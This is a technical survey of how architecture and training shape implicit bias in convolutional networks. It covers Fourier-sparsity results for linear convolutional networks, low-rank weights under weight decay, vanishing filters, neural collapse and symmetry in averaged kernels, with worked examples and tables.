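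The theorem is weaker for deeper networks. At depth 2, training reaches the true minimum of the penalty, but at greater depth Gunasekar and colleagues proved only that training reaches a stationary point, where small allowed changes do not lower the penalty to first order. For the image (3, 1, 1, 1), one such point at depth 3 uses all four frequencies, so the theorem does not guarantee a sparse result in this case.

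Frequencies matter here because convolution multiplies each one separately. Vardi describes the corresponding result for diagonal networks, which rescale each pixel separately in every layer and favor predictors that use few pixels. In *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) started fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks at the same predictor, and gradient descent took them along different paths. Other designs can produce other kinds of sparsity. In *Implicit Regularization for Group Sparsity*, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) proved that, for linear regression with early stopping, gradient descent tends to keep or drop a whole group of weights when they share a multiplier.

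### Kernel size and channels

Practical kernels are much narrower than the image. In *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2022) worked out the smallest total of squared weights that a two-layer linear network needs to produce a given predictor β when its kernel covers K of D pixels. If K is 1, the kernel only rescales the image, and this minimum is 2√D times the length of β, which favors no particular frequencies. If K equals D, the minimum is twice the sum of the magnitudes of β's Fourier coefficients, as before. For values of K between 1 and D, it generally has no simple formula but can be computed efficiently.

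| Kernel size on four pixels | Cost of (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cost of (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

A wider kernel reduces the weight norm needed to represent the uniform predictor, because the same kernel weights contribute to all four outputs. It does not reduce the norm needed for the single-pixel predictor.

The preference for few frequencies seems weak at ordinary kernel sizes. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that the cost always lies between 2√(D/K) and 2√D times the length of β. The costs of two predictors of equal length can therefore differ by at most a factor of 3 with a 3-by-3 kernel (K = 9), and by up to a factor of 28 with a kernel covering a whole 28-by-28 image.

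With several input channels, such as the three colors of a photograph, the predictor becomes a matrix with one column per channel. For K = 1, the penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm of this matrix, so it favors predictors whose channels have similar patterns. For full-width kernels, the penalty has one term per frequency, based on the combined size of all the channels' coefficients at that frequency, so it favors predictors whose channels use the same few frequencies.

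Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, with a single input channel, the number of output channels does not change the minimum total of squared weights needed to represent a function, even though each new channel adds weights. With several input channels, they conjectured that this minimum stops changing once there are at least as many output channels as input channels, and they proved this for kernel sizes K = 1 and K = D. Linear networks trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, whose images have three color channels, fit the conjecture. Their total of squared weights varied with one or two output channels but leveled off from three onward.

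These results describe the weights that produce each predictor with the smallest sum of squares, and they apply to gradient descent only to the extent that training finds such weights. Weight decay penalizes this sum directly, so it creates the same preference explicitly.

### Other symmetries

Ordinary convolution treats every shifted copy of an image the same way. Group convolution does the same for other sets of symmetries, such as the eight rotations and reflections of a square. In *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*, Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues (2022) extended the frequency result to linear networks built for any finite set of symmetries. They also extended it to some infinite sets, such as all rotations in three dimensions, for networks limited to a finite range of frequencies.

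For many symmetries, the order of operations matters, as it generally does when rotating and reflecting a square. Some Fourier coefficients are then matrices instead of single numbers, and the 2/L penalty applies to their singular values. Training therefore favors low-rank matrices at each generalized frequency. For ordinary shifts, every matrix is 1 by 1, and the penalty reduces to the earlier formula.

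A predictor that uses few frequencies must spread across many pixels, which is useful only if the right answer also depends on many pixels. Lawrence and colleagues cite an uncertainty principle under which, when the symmetries are shifts, the number of active pixels times the number of active frequencies is at least the total number of pixels. The single-pixel predictor has one active pixel and four active frequencies, and the uniform predictor has four active pixels and one active frequency. Lawrence and colleagues say that the effect on generalization depends on the task, and they measured the penalty only on training data.

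In one experiment, three linear networks learned to tell the digits 1 and 5 apart. The network built for shifts, rotations and reflections reached a smaller Fourier penalty for that group of symmetries than the ordinary convolutional and fully connected networks did. Since all three fitted the same data, the difference came from the architecture.

### Tests on ReLU networks

Lawrence and colleagues then added ReLUs between the layers. The network no longer reduces to a single linear predictor, so they approximated it by a linear function around each training example and averaged the Fourier penalty over these approximations. The penalty declined similarly in a network for the symmetries of a 30-sided polygon, trained on ten random points, and in a spherical network trained on rotated digits. This is encouraging, but a network can have few active frequencies around each example and still combine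 many across all its inputs.

Jagadeesan and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on the digits 0 and 1 and measured the sum of the squared weights after scaling the margin to 1. With 3-by-3 kernels, the sum was about 4.95 whether the network had one, two, four or eight output channels. It was about 10.6 with 1-by-1 kernels and 3.9 with 8-by-8 kernels. The first result matches the linear theory's prediction that the number of output channels would make almost no difference in these networks. The drop with kernel size is weaker evidence, because a larger kernel can always copy a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero. Neither measurement shows which frequencies the ReLU networks use.

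### Training toward short-range dependence

Linear networks can't show whether training favors relationships between nearby pixels, because they only add up separate contributions from each pixel. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2022) studies this question in deep convolutional networks that multiply values instead of using ReLUs. These networks combine neighboring parts of the image into larger regions, layer by layer, until the last layer covers the whole image.

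To measure dependence between two regions, they used the separation rank, the smallest number of terms needed to write the network's output as

g₁(A)h₁(B) + g₂(A)h₂(B) + …

where A and B are the pixels in the two regions. If A contains pixels a₁ and a₂ and B contains b₁ and b₂, the function a₁a₂b₁b₂ has separation rank 1. Changing B only rescales the function of A. The function a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ has rank 2, because B determines how much each pixel of A matters.

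Wherever the network combines regions, it sums several product terms, and the number of terms limits the separation rank there. Razin and colleagues proved that the size σ of each term changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/M), where M is the number of weight vectors multiplied in the term. When regions combine in pairs, M is 3, so the exponent is 4/3, the same as for singular values in a depth-3 matrix factorization. With small initial weights, large terms again outgrow small ones, so training tends to use few terms and build only weak dependence between distant regions.

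In experiments with four inputs, the network combined input 1 with 2 and, separately, 3 with 4. The dependence between the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} built up one component at a time and ended with low rank. The dependence between {1, 3} and {2, 4}, a split that was not part of the network's structure, showed no such pattern. The architecture therefore determined where the low rank appeared. "Short-range" is only an approximate description, because neighboring pixels on either side of the middle of an image meet only in the last layer, just like pixels at opposite edges.

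The proof of the growth rate assumes very small steps and balanced initial weights, although an approximate version allows for small imbalances. Razin and colleagues did not prove that training always reaches the lowest possible ranks. They also constructed data for which lowering the rank at one place requires raising it at another, so a single lowest solution may not exist.

### Countering the preference for nearby pixels

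Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training standard ReLU networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, on two tasks that require comparing distant parts of an image. In one, they placed two CIFAR-10 photographs up to 160 pixels apart on a black background, and the network had to decide whether they belonged to the same class. In the other, called Pathfinder, it had to decide whether a dashed curve connected two circles. As the photographs moved apart or the curves grew longer, test accuracy often fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

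They then added an explicit penalty meant to strengthen long-range dependence. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. Choose two separate regions of the image, A and B, at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels in A.
3. Replace the pixels in B with pixels from another training image and compute the gradient for A again.
4. Add a penalty to the loss that is larger the more closely the two gradients lie along the same line.

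If the output has separation rank 1, replacing B can change the length of the gradient for A or reverse it, but the gradient stays on the same line. In the rank-2 example, the gradient for A is (b₁, b₂), so replacing B can turn it in a new direction. The penalty therefore favors networks in which B changes how the output depends on A.

Test accuracy rose substantially on both tasks without any change to the architecture. It also rose when the original networks already used weight decay or dropout. A ResNet can therefore represent better long-range solutions than ordinary training finds.

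The experiment is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because the penalty pushes the network to use distant regions, which could help even if ordinary training failed for some other reason. ResNets also differ from the networks in the proof, which multiply values together and start with weights near zero. Measuring how the dependence between regions changes with the size of a ResNet's initial weights would be a more direct test.

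### Sparse connections and the limit on sharpness

Architecture can also affect training through the step size η, which limits the sharpness to about 2/η. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, asked what this limit implies when each hidden neuron receives only a small patch of the input. Their main model is a two-layer ReLU network that applies the same neurons to every patch and averages the results. They also proved an analogous result without weight sharing, so the effect does not depend on it.

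They proved that, in any network within the sharpness limit,

Σ |v|‖w‖g ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

The sum runs over the hidden neurons, v and w are a neuron's outgoing and incoming weights, R is the largest allowed input length, and L is the training loss. The factor g measures how broadly a neuron responds to the training patches. If p is the share of patches that activate it, then

g = a√(p² + ‖m‖²)

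where a is the neuron's average output after scaling w to length 1, and m is the average patch, with patches that do not activate the neuron counted as zero.

The limit therefore constrains neurons that respond to many patches and barely affects those that respond to very few. With 3-by-3 kernels and no padding, 100 CIFAR-10 images contain 90,000 patches. If a neuron responds to just one of them and patches have length at most 1, g is around 10⁻¹⁰, so the neuron can have very large weights. A network could use such neurons to memorize individual images.

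On a sphere, a flat cut can separate any single point from the rest, so the sharpness limit gives no useful guarantee for fully connected networks on such data. Convolutional networks process small patches of the input, which are harder to separate. If an input of length 1 has 900 coordinates, a patch of nine typically has a length of only about 0.1, so the patches lie close together near the origin. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Liang and colleagues proved that the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6) with n examples, when the patches are small and the input is large. At that rate, halving the gap takes 64 times as many examples. The bound also contains constants that depend on the input's dimension, so it is a better guide to how fast the gap shrinks than to its size.

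Small patches alone do not prevent a network from fitting noisy labels at low sharpness. Liang and colleagues took points on a three-dimensional sphere and added two zeros after each coordinate, giving nine inputs. Patches of three neighboring inputs contain one coordinate and two zeros, so they all lie on a line. If a patch instead takes every third input, it can contain all three coordinates and so lie on the sphere. They proved that when each example with a nonzero label has a unique patch of length 1, and no patch is longer, a network can fit any labels with a sharpness close to 1 for large datasets. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of 10. In an experiment with random patches on a sphere, gradient descent fit noisy labels while the sharpness stayed near this limit.

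Patches of natural images vary along far fewer directions than full images do. In CIFAR-10, three directions account for 90% of the variation in 3-by-3 color patches, which have 27 values each, while full images need more than 100. Liang and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network and a fully connected one of the same width on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, using the full dataset at every step. Both ended with a sharpness near 10, but the fully connected network fitted the noise, while the convolutional network's training error stopped falling near the noise level and its error on the underlying task was lower.

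This result fits the theory, but the two networks also differ in what they can easily express. Each convolutional neuron has 27 incoming weights instead of 3,072, and averaging over patches discards the patches' positions. Training the same convolutional network with much smaller steps would help show how much of its resistance to noise comes from the sharpness limit.

This account is even harder to apply to deep networks, because every layer after the first receives patches of features that change during training. These patches can also be large. A 3-by-3 convolution over 512 channels takes in 4,608 values at a time, more than a whole CIFAR-10 image. Depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately, keep patches small, with 49 values for a 7-by-7 kernel. The random-label experiment showed that even convolutional architecture and training together do not prevent memorization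 in general.

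## Low-rank weights and neural collapse in trained classifiers

Trained image classifiers often use fewer dimensions than they have available. A layer's weight matrix may have only a few large singular values. The features entering the last layer may also converge toward a single point per class, so that ten classes span only nine dimensions. Researchers call this second pattern neural collapse. People usually train these networks with weight decay, so the main question is whether either pattern appears without it.

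### Turning a convolutional layer into a matrix

To measure the rank of a convolutional layer, researchers flatten it into a matrix with one filter per row. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3-by-3 kernels becomes a 64-by-576 matrix. If this matrix had rank 1, every filter would be a multiple of the same pattern.

Trained weights are never exactly low-rank, so a softer count is useful. The stable rank is

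(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. The numerator equals the sum of all the squared weights. For example, take two filters with 2-by-2 kernels and one input channel, which flatten to (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). They are perpendicular and equally long, so both squared singular values are 4 and the stable rank is 2. If the second filter is (1, 1, 1, 0) instead, the squared weights add up to 7 and the largest squared singular value is about 6.54. The stable rank is then 1.07, although the ordinary rank is still 2.

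Other measures of rank can give very different values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has an ordinary rank of 100 and a stable rank of 1.99. Its effective rank, the entropy-based measure from the matrix completion experiments, is about 88. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) uses effective rank because stable rank can stay near 1 while many directions are still in use.

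Even random weights have less than the maximum stable rank. In a 64-by-576 matrix of independent random weights, the largest singular value is about √64 + √576 = 32 times the weights' standard deviation, so the stable rank is about 64 × 576 / 32² = 36. A trained layer of this size with a stable rank of 30 would be only slightly below the random value.

### How weight decay erases old directions

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) explains how SGD with weight decay can lower the rank of weight matrices. The argument starts with the gradient for a single image. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for each weight is its input times the sensitivity of the loss to its output, so the gradient matrix is a column times a row and has rank 1. A convolutional layer adds up one such product for each position where the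 kernel is applied, so its gradient has rank at most m, the number of positions. For a batch of B images, the rank is at most mB.

Weight decay shrinks the existing weights a little at each step. With step size η and a penalty of λ times the squared weights, the update is

W ← (1 − 2ηλ)W − ηG

where G is the batch gradient. After n steps, the weights are (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ times their old value, plus a weighted sum of n batch gradients. This sum has rank at most mBn, and the contribution of the old weights fades exponentially. In the earlier example with x + 2y = 5, weight decay would gradually remove the piece (2.4, −1.2) that training from (3, 0) left unchanged.

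If the overall size of the weights settles down, then after enough training W/‖W‖ is within ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

mB log(2/ε) / (2ηλ)

The bound doesn't depend on the width of the layer, but it is usually far too large to be informative. Galanti and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 10,000 units per layer, using batches of 6, a step size of 0.1 and a λ of 0.008. With an ε of 0.3, the bound is about 7,100. The bound is worse for convolutional layers. If a layer has 512 filters and 16 kernel positions, the bound reaches 512, the highest rank the layer can have, after only four batches of 8 images. But with a step size of 0.1 and a λ of 0.0005, weight decay takes about 10,000 steps to shrink old weights to 37% of their size.

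The argument is more useful for predicting which settings lower the rank. Smaller batches, larger steps and stronger weight decay should all lower it, and batch size should matter little without weight decay. Galanti and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs (passes through the data). They measured rank by counting the singular values in each layer that were larger than a thousandth of the largest one, then averaging over the layers. The predictions held, and batch size had almost no effect on rank when weight decay was set to zero. Further tests on VGG-16, fully connected networks and a small vision transformer gave similar results.

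Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with four levels of weight decay, including none. Effective rank generally fell during training, and stronger weight decay lowered it further. Too much weight decay shrank all the weights toward zero. A small amount may have little effect on rank. In the language models studied in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the default weight decay of 0.1 left the attention matrices nearly full-rank, while 1.0 roughly halved the rank of one type of attention matrix.

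The training data also affect the rank of the weights. Yunis trained networks without weight decay on true and on random labels, and the middle layers had a lower effective rank with true labels. The difference was clearest in a fully connected network and weaker in VGG. Large singular values also grew faster than small ones, as in matrix factorization. But the theory for matrix factorization assumes that the singular vectors of neighboring layers align, and Yunis found only weak alignment in the larger networks, so the theory cannot fully explain the result.

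### Rank at the end of training

Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, studied the weights at which training comes to rest. There, the loss gradient and weight decay cancel in every layer:

λW = −∂L/∂W

Rudoler and colleagues used this condition to estimate penalties. In a deep linear network with one output, it forces every hidden layer to have rank 1. Each example's gradient is a column that depends on the layers above, times a row that depends on the example and the layers below. Without a nonlinear function, the column points in the same direction for every example, so the sum over all examples is still one column times one row, and W is a multiple of that sum.

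This argument fails for ReLU networks because different examples activate different neurons. For nonlinear networks, Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori proved a weaker result about the ratio of σ₁ to the norm of W, which equals 1/√(stable rank). The average of this ratio over the layers must exceed a bound that rises with λ. At common settings, the bound is too low to be informative. With ten layers and λ = 0.0005, it is about 0.0024, but any matrix with 512 rows has a ratio of at least 0.044. In their experiments, the ratio rose with weight decay even in networks that misclassified many examples, so low rank does not show that a network has learned its task well.

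Other proofs give more specific results in restricted settings. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves that the weights of a two-layer ReLU network trained with SGD and weight decay end up close to a rank-2 matrix once the batch gradients are small. Even without weight decay or any other penalty, the layers of a deep linear classifier approach rank 1 under gradient flow, as Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2019. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the initial weights become an ever smaller share of the total. Unlimited weight growth can therefore have the same effect on rank as weight decay, but real training stops after a finite time.

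### How a penalty on size becomes a penalty on rank

Weight decay favors low rank when it applies to the factors of a product of matrices, but it does not directly do so when it applies to a single matrix. For a single matrix, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values, which is the same for singular values of 4 and 3 as for 5 and 0.

Suppose W = AB, and the penalty on this factorization is ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. For single numbers, ½(a² + b²) is at least |ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. Factoring 9 as 3 × 3 therefore gives the smallest possible penalty, 9, while 9 × 1 gives 41.

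For a matrix, we can split each piece σuvᵀ of the singular value decomposition into √σ·u and √σ·vᵀ. Each piece then costs σ, so the total cost is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. No other split is cheaper. For any A and B whose product is W,

Σσᵢ = Σ uᵢᵀABvᵢ ≤ ½ Σ (‖Aᵀuᵢ‖² + ‖Bvᵢ‖²) ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first inequality is the one for single numbers, applied to vectors. The second holds because the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the v's, so the sums cannot exceed the full squared norms.

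In the factored model, the penalty is 7 for singular values of 4 and 3, and 5 for singular values of 5 and 0. The penalty can also remove weak directions completely. Suppose the target singular values are 4 and 0.3, with a squared-error loss of ½(σ − target)² for each and a penalty strength of 0.5. Weight decay on W divides both by 1.5, giving 2.67 and 0.2. Weight decay on the factors subtracts 0.5 from each and stops at zero, giving 3.5 and 0.

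With L factors, the penalty is proportional to the sum of σ^(2/L), as in the linear convolutional networks, so greater depth favors low rank more strongly. The equality is exact only when no nonlinear function separates the factors. ReLUs separate most layers of an image classifier, so the result is only a rough guide for them.

### Filters that vanish

When a filter becomes inactive, its row of the weight matrix no longer contributes to the layer's output. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with seven convolutional layers, batch normalization and ReLUs. They called a filter inactive if its output stayed below 10⁻¹² for every training image. Removing these filters did not change the test error.

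They compared SGD with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. They applied weight decay either by adding the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient before Adam rescales it, or by shrinking the weights in a separate step, as in AdamW.

| Optimizer and penalty | Inactive filters, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Inactive filters, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
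|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, none | 0% | 11.3% | 0% | 40.1% |
| SGD, 0.0001 in the gradient | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD, 0.001 in the gradient | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
| Adam, none | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, 0.0001 in the gradient | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, 0.0001 as a separate step | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |

Almost no filters vanished without weight decay, so it was necessary, but the strength of its effect depended on the optimizer. SGD lost no filters without weight decay in these runs, even though it used random batches of 40 images, so neuron collapse caused by batch noise does not explain the result.

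Mehta and colleagues suggested that selective filters, which respond to few images, are most at risk. A selective filter rarely gets a gradient from the loss, but weight decay shrinks it at every step. In the later layers, Adam learned more selective filters than SGD did.

Adam also amplifies a weight penalty that is included in the gradient. If a weight of 0.1 gets no gradient from the loss, a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 gives it a gradient of 0.00001. Adam divides this gradient by its usual size, also about 0.00001, so the weight moves by nearly a full step of 0.001 and can lose most of its size within a few hundred steps. Shrinking the weight in a separate step instead, by multiplying it by 0.9999 each time, removes only 1% in 100 steps.

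Harder tasks left fewer filters inactive. With Adam and the penalty included in the gradient, 70% of filters became inactive when the network classified rendered objects on clean backgrounds, and 57% when the backgrounds were cluttered. On ImageNet, the effect disappeared in this network. *Emergence of Implicit Filter Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2019) added results for newer networks such as ResNet-50.

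### The four parts of neural collapse

Neural collapse concerns the features a network computes, not the rank of its weights. Let h be the last layer's input vector for an image. This layer gives class c the score ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Let μ_c be the average of h over the training images of class c, μ_G the average over all training images, and C the number of classes.

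*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described four changes that occur together late in training.

| Name | What happens | Formula in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Images of a class get the same features | Σ_W = 0 |
| NC2 | Class averages spread out evenly | Equal lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ and pairwise cosines of −1/(C − 1) |
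| NC3 | The last layer's weights line up with the class averages | Wᵀ/‖W‖ = M/‖M‖ |
| NC4 | The network picks the class with the nearest average | argmax (⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c) = argmin ‖h − μ_c‖ |

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images. The rows of W are the vectors w_c, and the columns of M are the vectors μ_c − μ_G.

The cosine in NC2 follows from the centering. When the classes are equally large, the vectors μ_c − μ_G add up to zero. If we scale them to length 1 and every pair has the same cosine, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1) × cosine. Setting this to zero gives a cosine of −1/(C − 1). This is −0.5 for three classes, whose means form an equilateral triangle, and about −0.11 for ten. No arrangement of C vectors can make all the pairwise cosines lower. Because the vectors add up to zero, they span only C − 1 dimensions.

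NC4 follows from the other parts under standard assumptions about the last layer. The squared distance from h to μ_c is

‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨h − μ_G, μ_c − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and under NC2 so is the last. The nearest class average is therefore the one with the largest inner product, and that class also has the highest score when w_c is proportional to μ_c − μ_G.

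### Measurements in 21 networks

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet (a design in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones) on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used equal numbers of images per class and no data augmentation. They trained 480 networks with different step sizes and, for each of the 21 combinations of design and dataset, kept the one with the lowest final test error.

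They measured NC1 with Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, which compares the spread within classes to the distance between them. Here Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse within the dimensions the averages span. For NC2, they tracked how much the lengths varied and how far the cosines were from −1/(C − 1). All these measures fell during training and kept falling after the networks had classified nearly every training image correctly. The classifier also disagreed less and less with the nearest-average rule on test images.

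These measurements show that the pattern is common in image classifiers, but they do not establish its cause, because every network used SGD with momentum and weight decay.

### Whether collapse needs weight decay

Most explanations of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, which ignores the images and the layers that process them and treats each training image's features as numbers that training can set freely. The scores are then a product of two matrices, the last layer's weights W and the features H. With weight decay on both, the smallest penalty that can produce given scores is their nuclear norm, as in the earlier calculation, and several groups have proved that minimizing the training loss plus this penalty gives neural collapse. However, ordinary weight decay acts on the network's weights, not directly on its features.

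Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, proved that the same model reaches neural collapse when trained by gradient flow on cross-entropy alone, without weight decay. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, as they did in the linear convolutional networks, and their direction approaches collapse.

Earlier proofs did not rule out that training could instead approach a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum. Garrod and colleagues ruled this out for a special initialization that keeps the singular vectors fixed and requires the number of classes to be a power of two. They found a measure of distance from collapse that falls throughout training, although more familiar measures can rise at first when there are eight or more classes.

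The proof allows collapse to take an extremely long time. The gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−margin), where the margin is the gap between the correct score and the next highest. Moving from a margin of 10 to 20 therefore takes around 10,000 times as long as reaching 10. A network with poor initial weights can stay near an arrangement other than collapse for longer than anyone would train it.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, tested the effect of weight decay in about 3,900 training runs of small ResNet and VGG networks. Strong collapse appeared only with weight decay, and it became stronger as weight decay increased under SGD. A ResNet trained on Fashion-MNIST with SGD and weight decay ended with NC1, NC2 and NC3 at 0.05, 0.29 and 0.35, where zero means complete collapse. Weight decay is therefore necessary for strong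 collapse in training runs of ordinary length, although collapse might appear without it if training continued long enough.

Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss alone cannot change the sum of the class vectors w_c. For an image with features h, the gradient for w_c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Over all classes, the p_c and the y_c each add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero. Neural collapse requires the sum of the class vectors to vanish relative to their size. Without weight decay, this can happen only if the vectors grow until they are much larger than their initial sum. With weight decay, each step of plain SGD shrinks the sum by a fixed fraction. For a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the sum halves about every 14,000 steps. Momentum speeds this up, and Zhao and colleagues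 found that more momentum strengthened collapse even when the final training loss was the same.

Adam changes this balance because it rescales each gradient separately. If the gradients for three classes are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, they add up to zero, but their signs add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues proved that in a simplified AdamW that uses only the signs, the sum of the class vectors settles at a value above zero. The way weight decay enters Adam affected neural collapse on Fashion-MNIST, as well as the number of vanished filters. Adam with the penalty in the gradient ended with NC1, NC2 and NC3 at 0.04, 0.29 and 0.29, while AdamW ended at 0.20, 0.54 and 0.78.

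### Depth favors lower rank than collapse

Two-factor models leave out most of a deep network. In 2024, two groups extended the unconstrained features model to more layers and found that, with weight decay, neural collapse was no longer optimal because lower-rank solutions had lower regularized loss. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) showed that depth alone has the same effect, even without weight decay.

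Low-rank matrices keep more of their size when multiplied together. If a matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal nonzero singular values, each of them is 1/√r. A product of k such matrices, with their singular directions aligned, has nonzero singular values of r^(−k/2). For four matrices, this is 1/81 at rank 9 and 1/4 at rank 2.

The lower-rank solutions place the classes closer together, so the best choice depends on depth. The table shows the margin for three arrangements of ten classes when every factor has norm 1.

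| Arrangement of ten classes | Rank | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 9 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.0014 |
| Five pairs of opposite vectors | 5 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.0040 |
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0048 |

Of the three solutions, neural collapse has the largest margin when there are two factors, the opposite pairs have the largest with three or four, and the circle has the largest with six. Garrod and colleagues (2026) proved that neural collapse is not optimal when there are three factors and at least six classes, or at least four factors and at least four classes. As the number of factors goes to infinity, the circle becomes the best of a broad family of solutions.

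Deep networks could still show neural collapse because it remains a local optimum, so training can reach it and stay there. Wide networks with random initial weights also tend to move toward collapse early in training. Experiments suggest that models with weight decay tend toward collapse too, since researchers had to use a large penalty to prevent it. The theory therefore explains why collapse is possible in deep networks better than why it is so common.

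Collapse can also extend below the last layer. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found a similar pattern in ResNets that predict numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph. In the last several layers, most of the variation in the features lay in as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict. They found that weight decay was necessary for this collapse.

If the inputs to a fully connected layer collapse to ten points, the layer's gradient has rank at most 10, even over the whole dataset. Weight decay then removes the other directions from the weights. This connects collapsed features to low-rank weights, a link that *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) also studies. The rank limit is much tighter than the one set by the number of images in a batch, but it applies only to layers whose inputs have collapsed.

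### Whether fewer dimensions help a network generalize

The evidence that low rank improves generalization is mixed. When Galanti and colleagues used smaller batches, both rank and test error fell, but smaller batches also change the sharpness and the gradient penalty. They concluded that low rank has only a marginal effect on generalization. Andriianov and colleagues tested rank more directly by replacing ordinary weight decay with a nuclear-norm penalty. This raised test accuracy by up to 17.8 points when they trained on 3,000 MNIST images with 60% of the labels randomized. Low rank can therefore help when many labels are wrong, at least if an explicit penalty produces it.

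In their study of neural collapse, Papyan and colleagues compared the test accuracy of 21 networks when they first fitted the training data with their accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy rose in 18 of the networks, and the median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for both ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%. The step size also decreased on a schedule during training, so the gains may not come from collapse.

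Collapse on the training images does not carry over fully to new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed less fully on test images. Complete collapse onto the correct class averages would require perfect test accuracy, since a misclassified image cannot be at the average of its own class. The nearest-average rule can still hold on test images, because it requires only that the network predict the class with the nearest average, even if that class is wrong.

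The unconstrained features model also cannot explain generalization, because it never uses the images. It predicts the same collapse for true and random labels, although only networks trained on true labels do well on new images.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse* reports several settings in which networks with more collapse on the training data did worse on test images or on new tasks. Other researchers have found that collapse helps with new tasks, so the effect probably depends on what the new task requires. For example, a network that gives every dog the same features has discarded the information needed to tell breeds apart.

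## Symmetry in the average kernels of trained convolutional networks

Shuffling the columns of a weight matrix does not change its rank, so rank does not measure how the weights are arranged inside each kernel. To look for order in that arrangement, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, averaged the kernels in each layer of trained networks. Most of the averages barely changed when rotated or mirrored, although individual filters often favor one direction.

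The architecture does not force this symmetry, because the weights inside a kernel can take any values. The training objective does not require it either. Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that it may be a useful inductive bias of convolutional networks.

### Scoring a mean kernel

The mean kernel of a layer is the average of all its kernels, taken position by position. In a layer with 3-by-3 kernels, the mean kernel's top-left weight is the average of all the top-left weights, and the other eight weights are computed the same way. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 4,096 kernels, and averaging reduces them to one.

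Of a square's eight symmetries (its rotations and reflections), one leaves everything in place and so cannot reveal any asymmetry. Alsallakh and colleagues apply the other seven to the mean kernel K and measure how much each one changes it:

S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖

Here K̂ is the mean kernel divided by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and T runs over the seven symmetries. Two kernels of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the sum cannot exceed 14. A kernel that is the same after every rotation and reflection scores 1.

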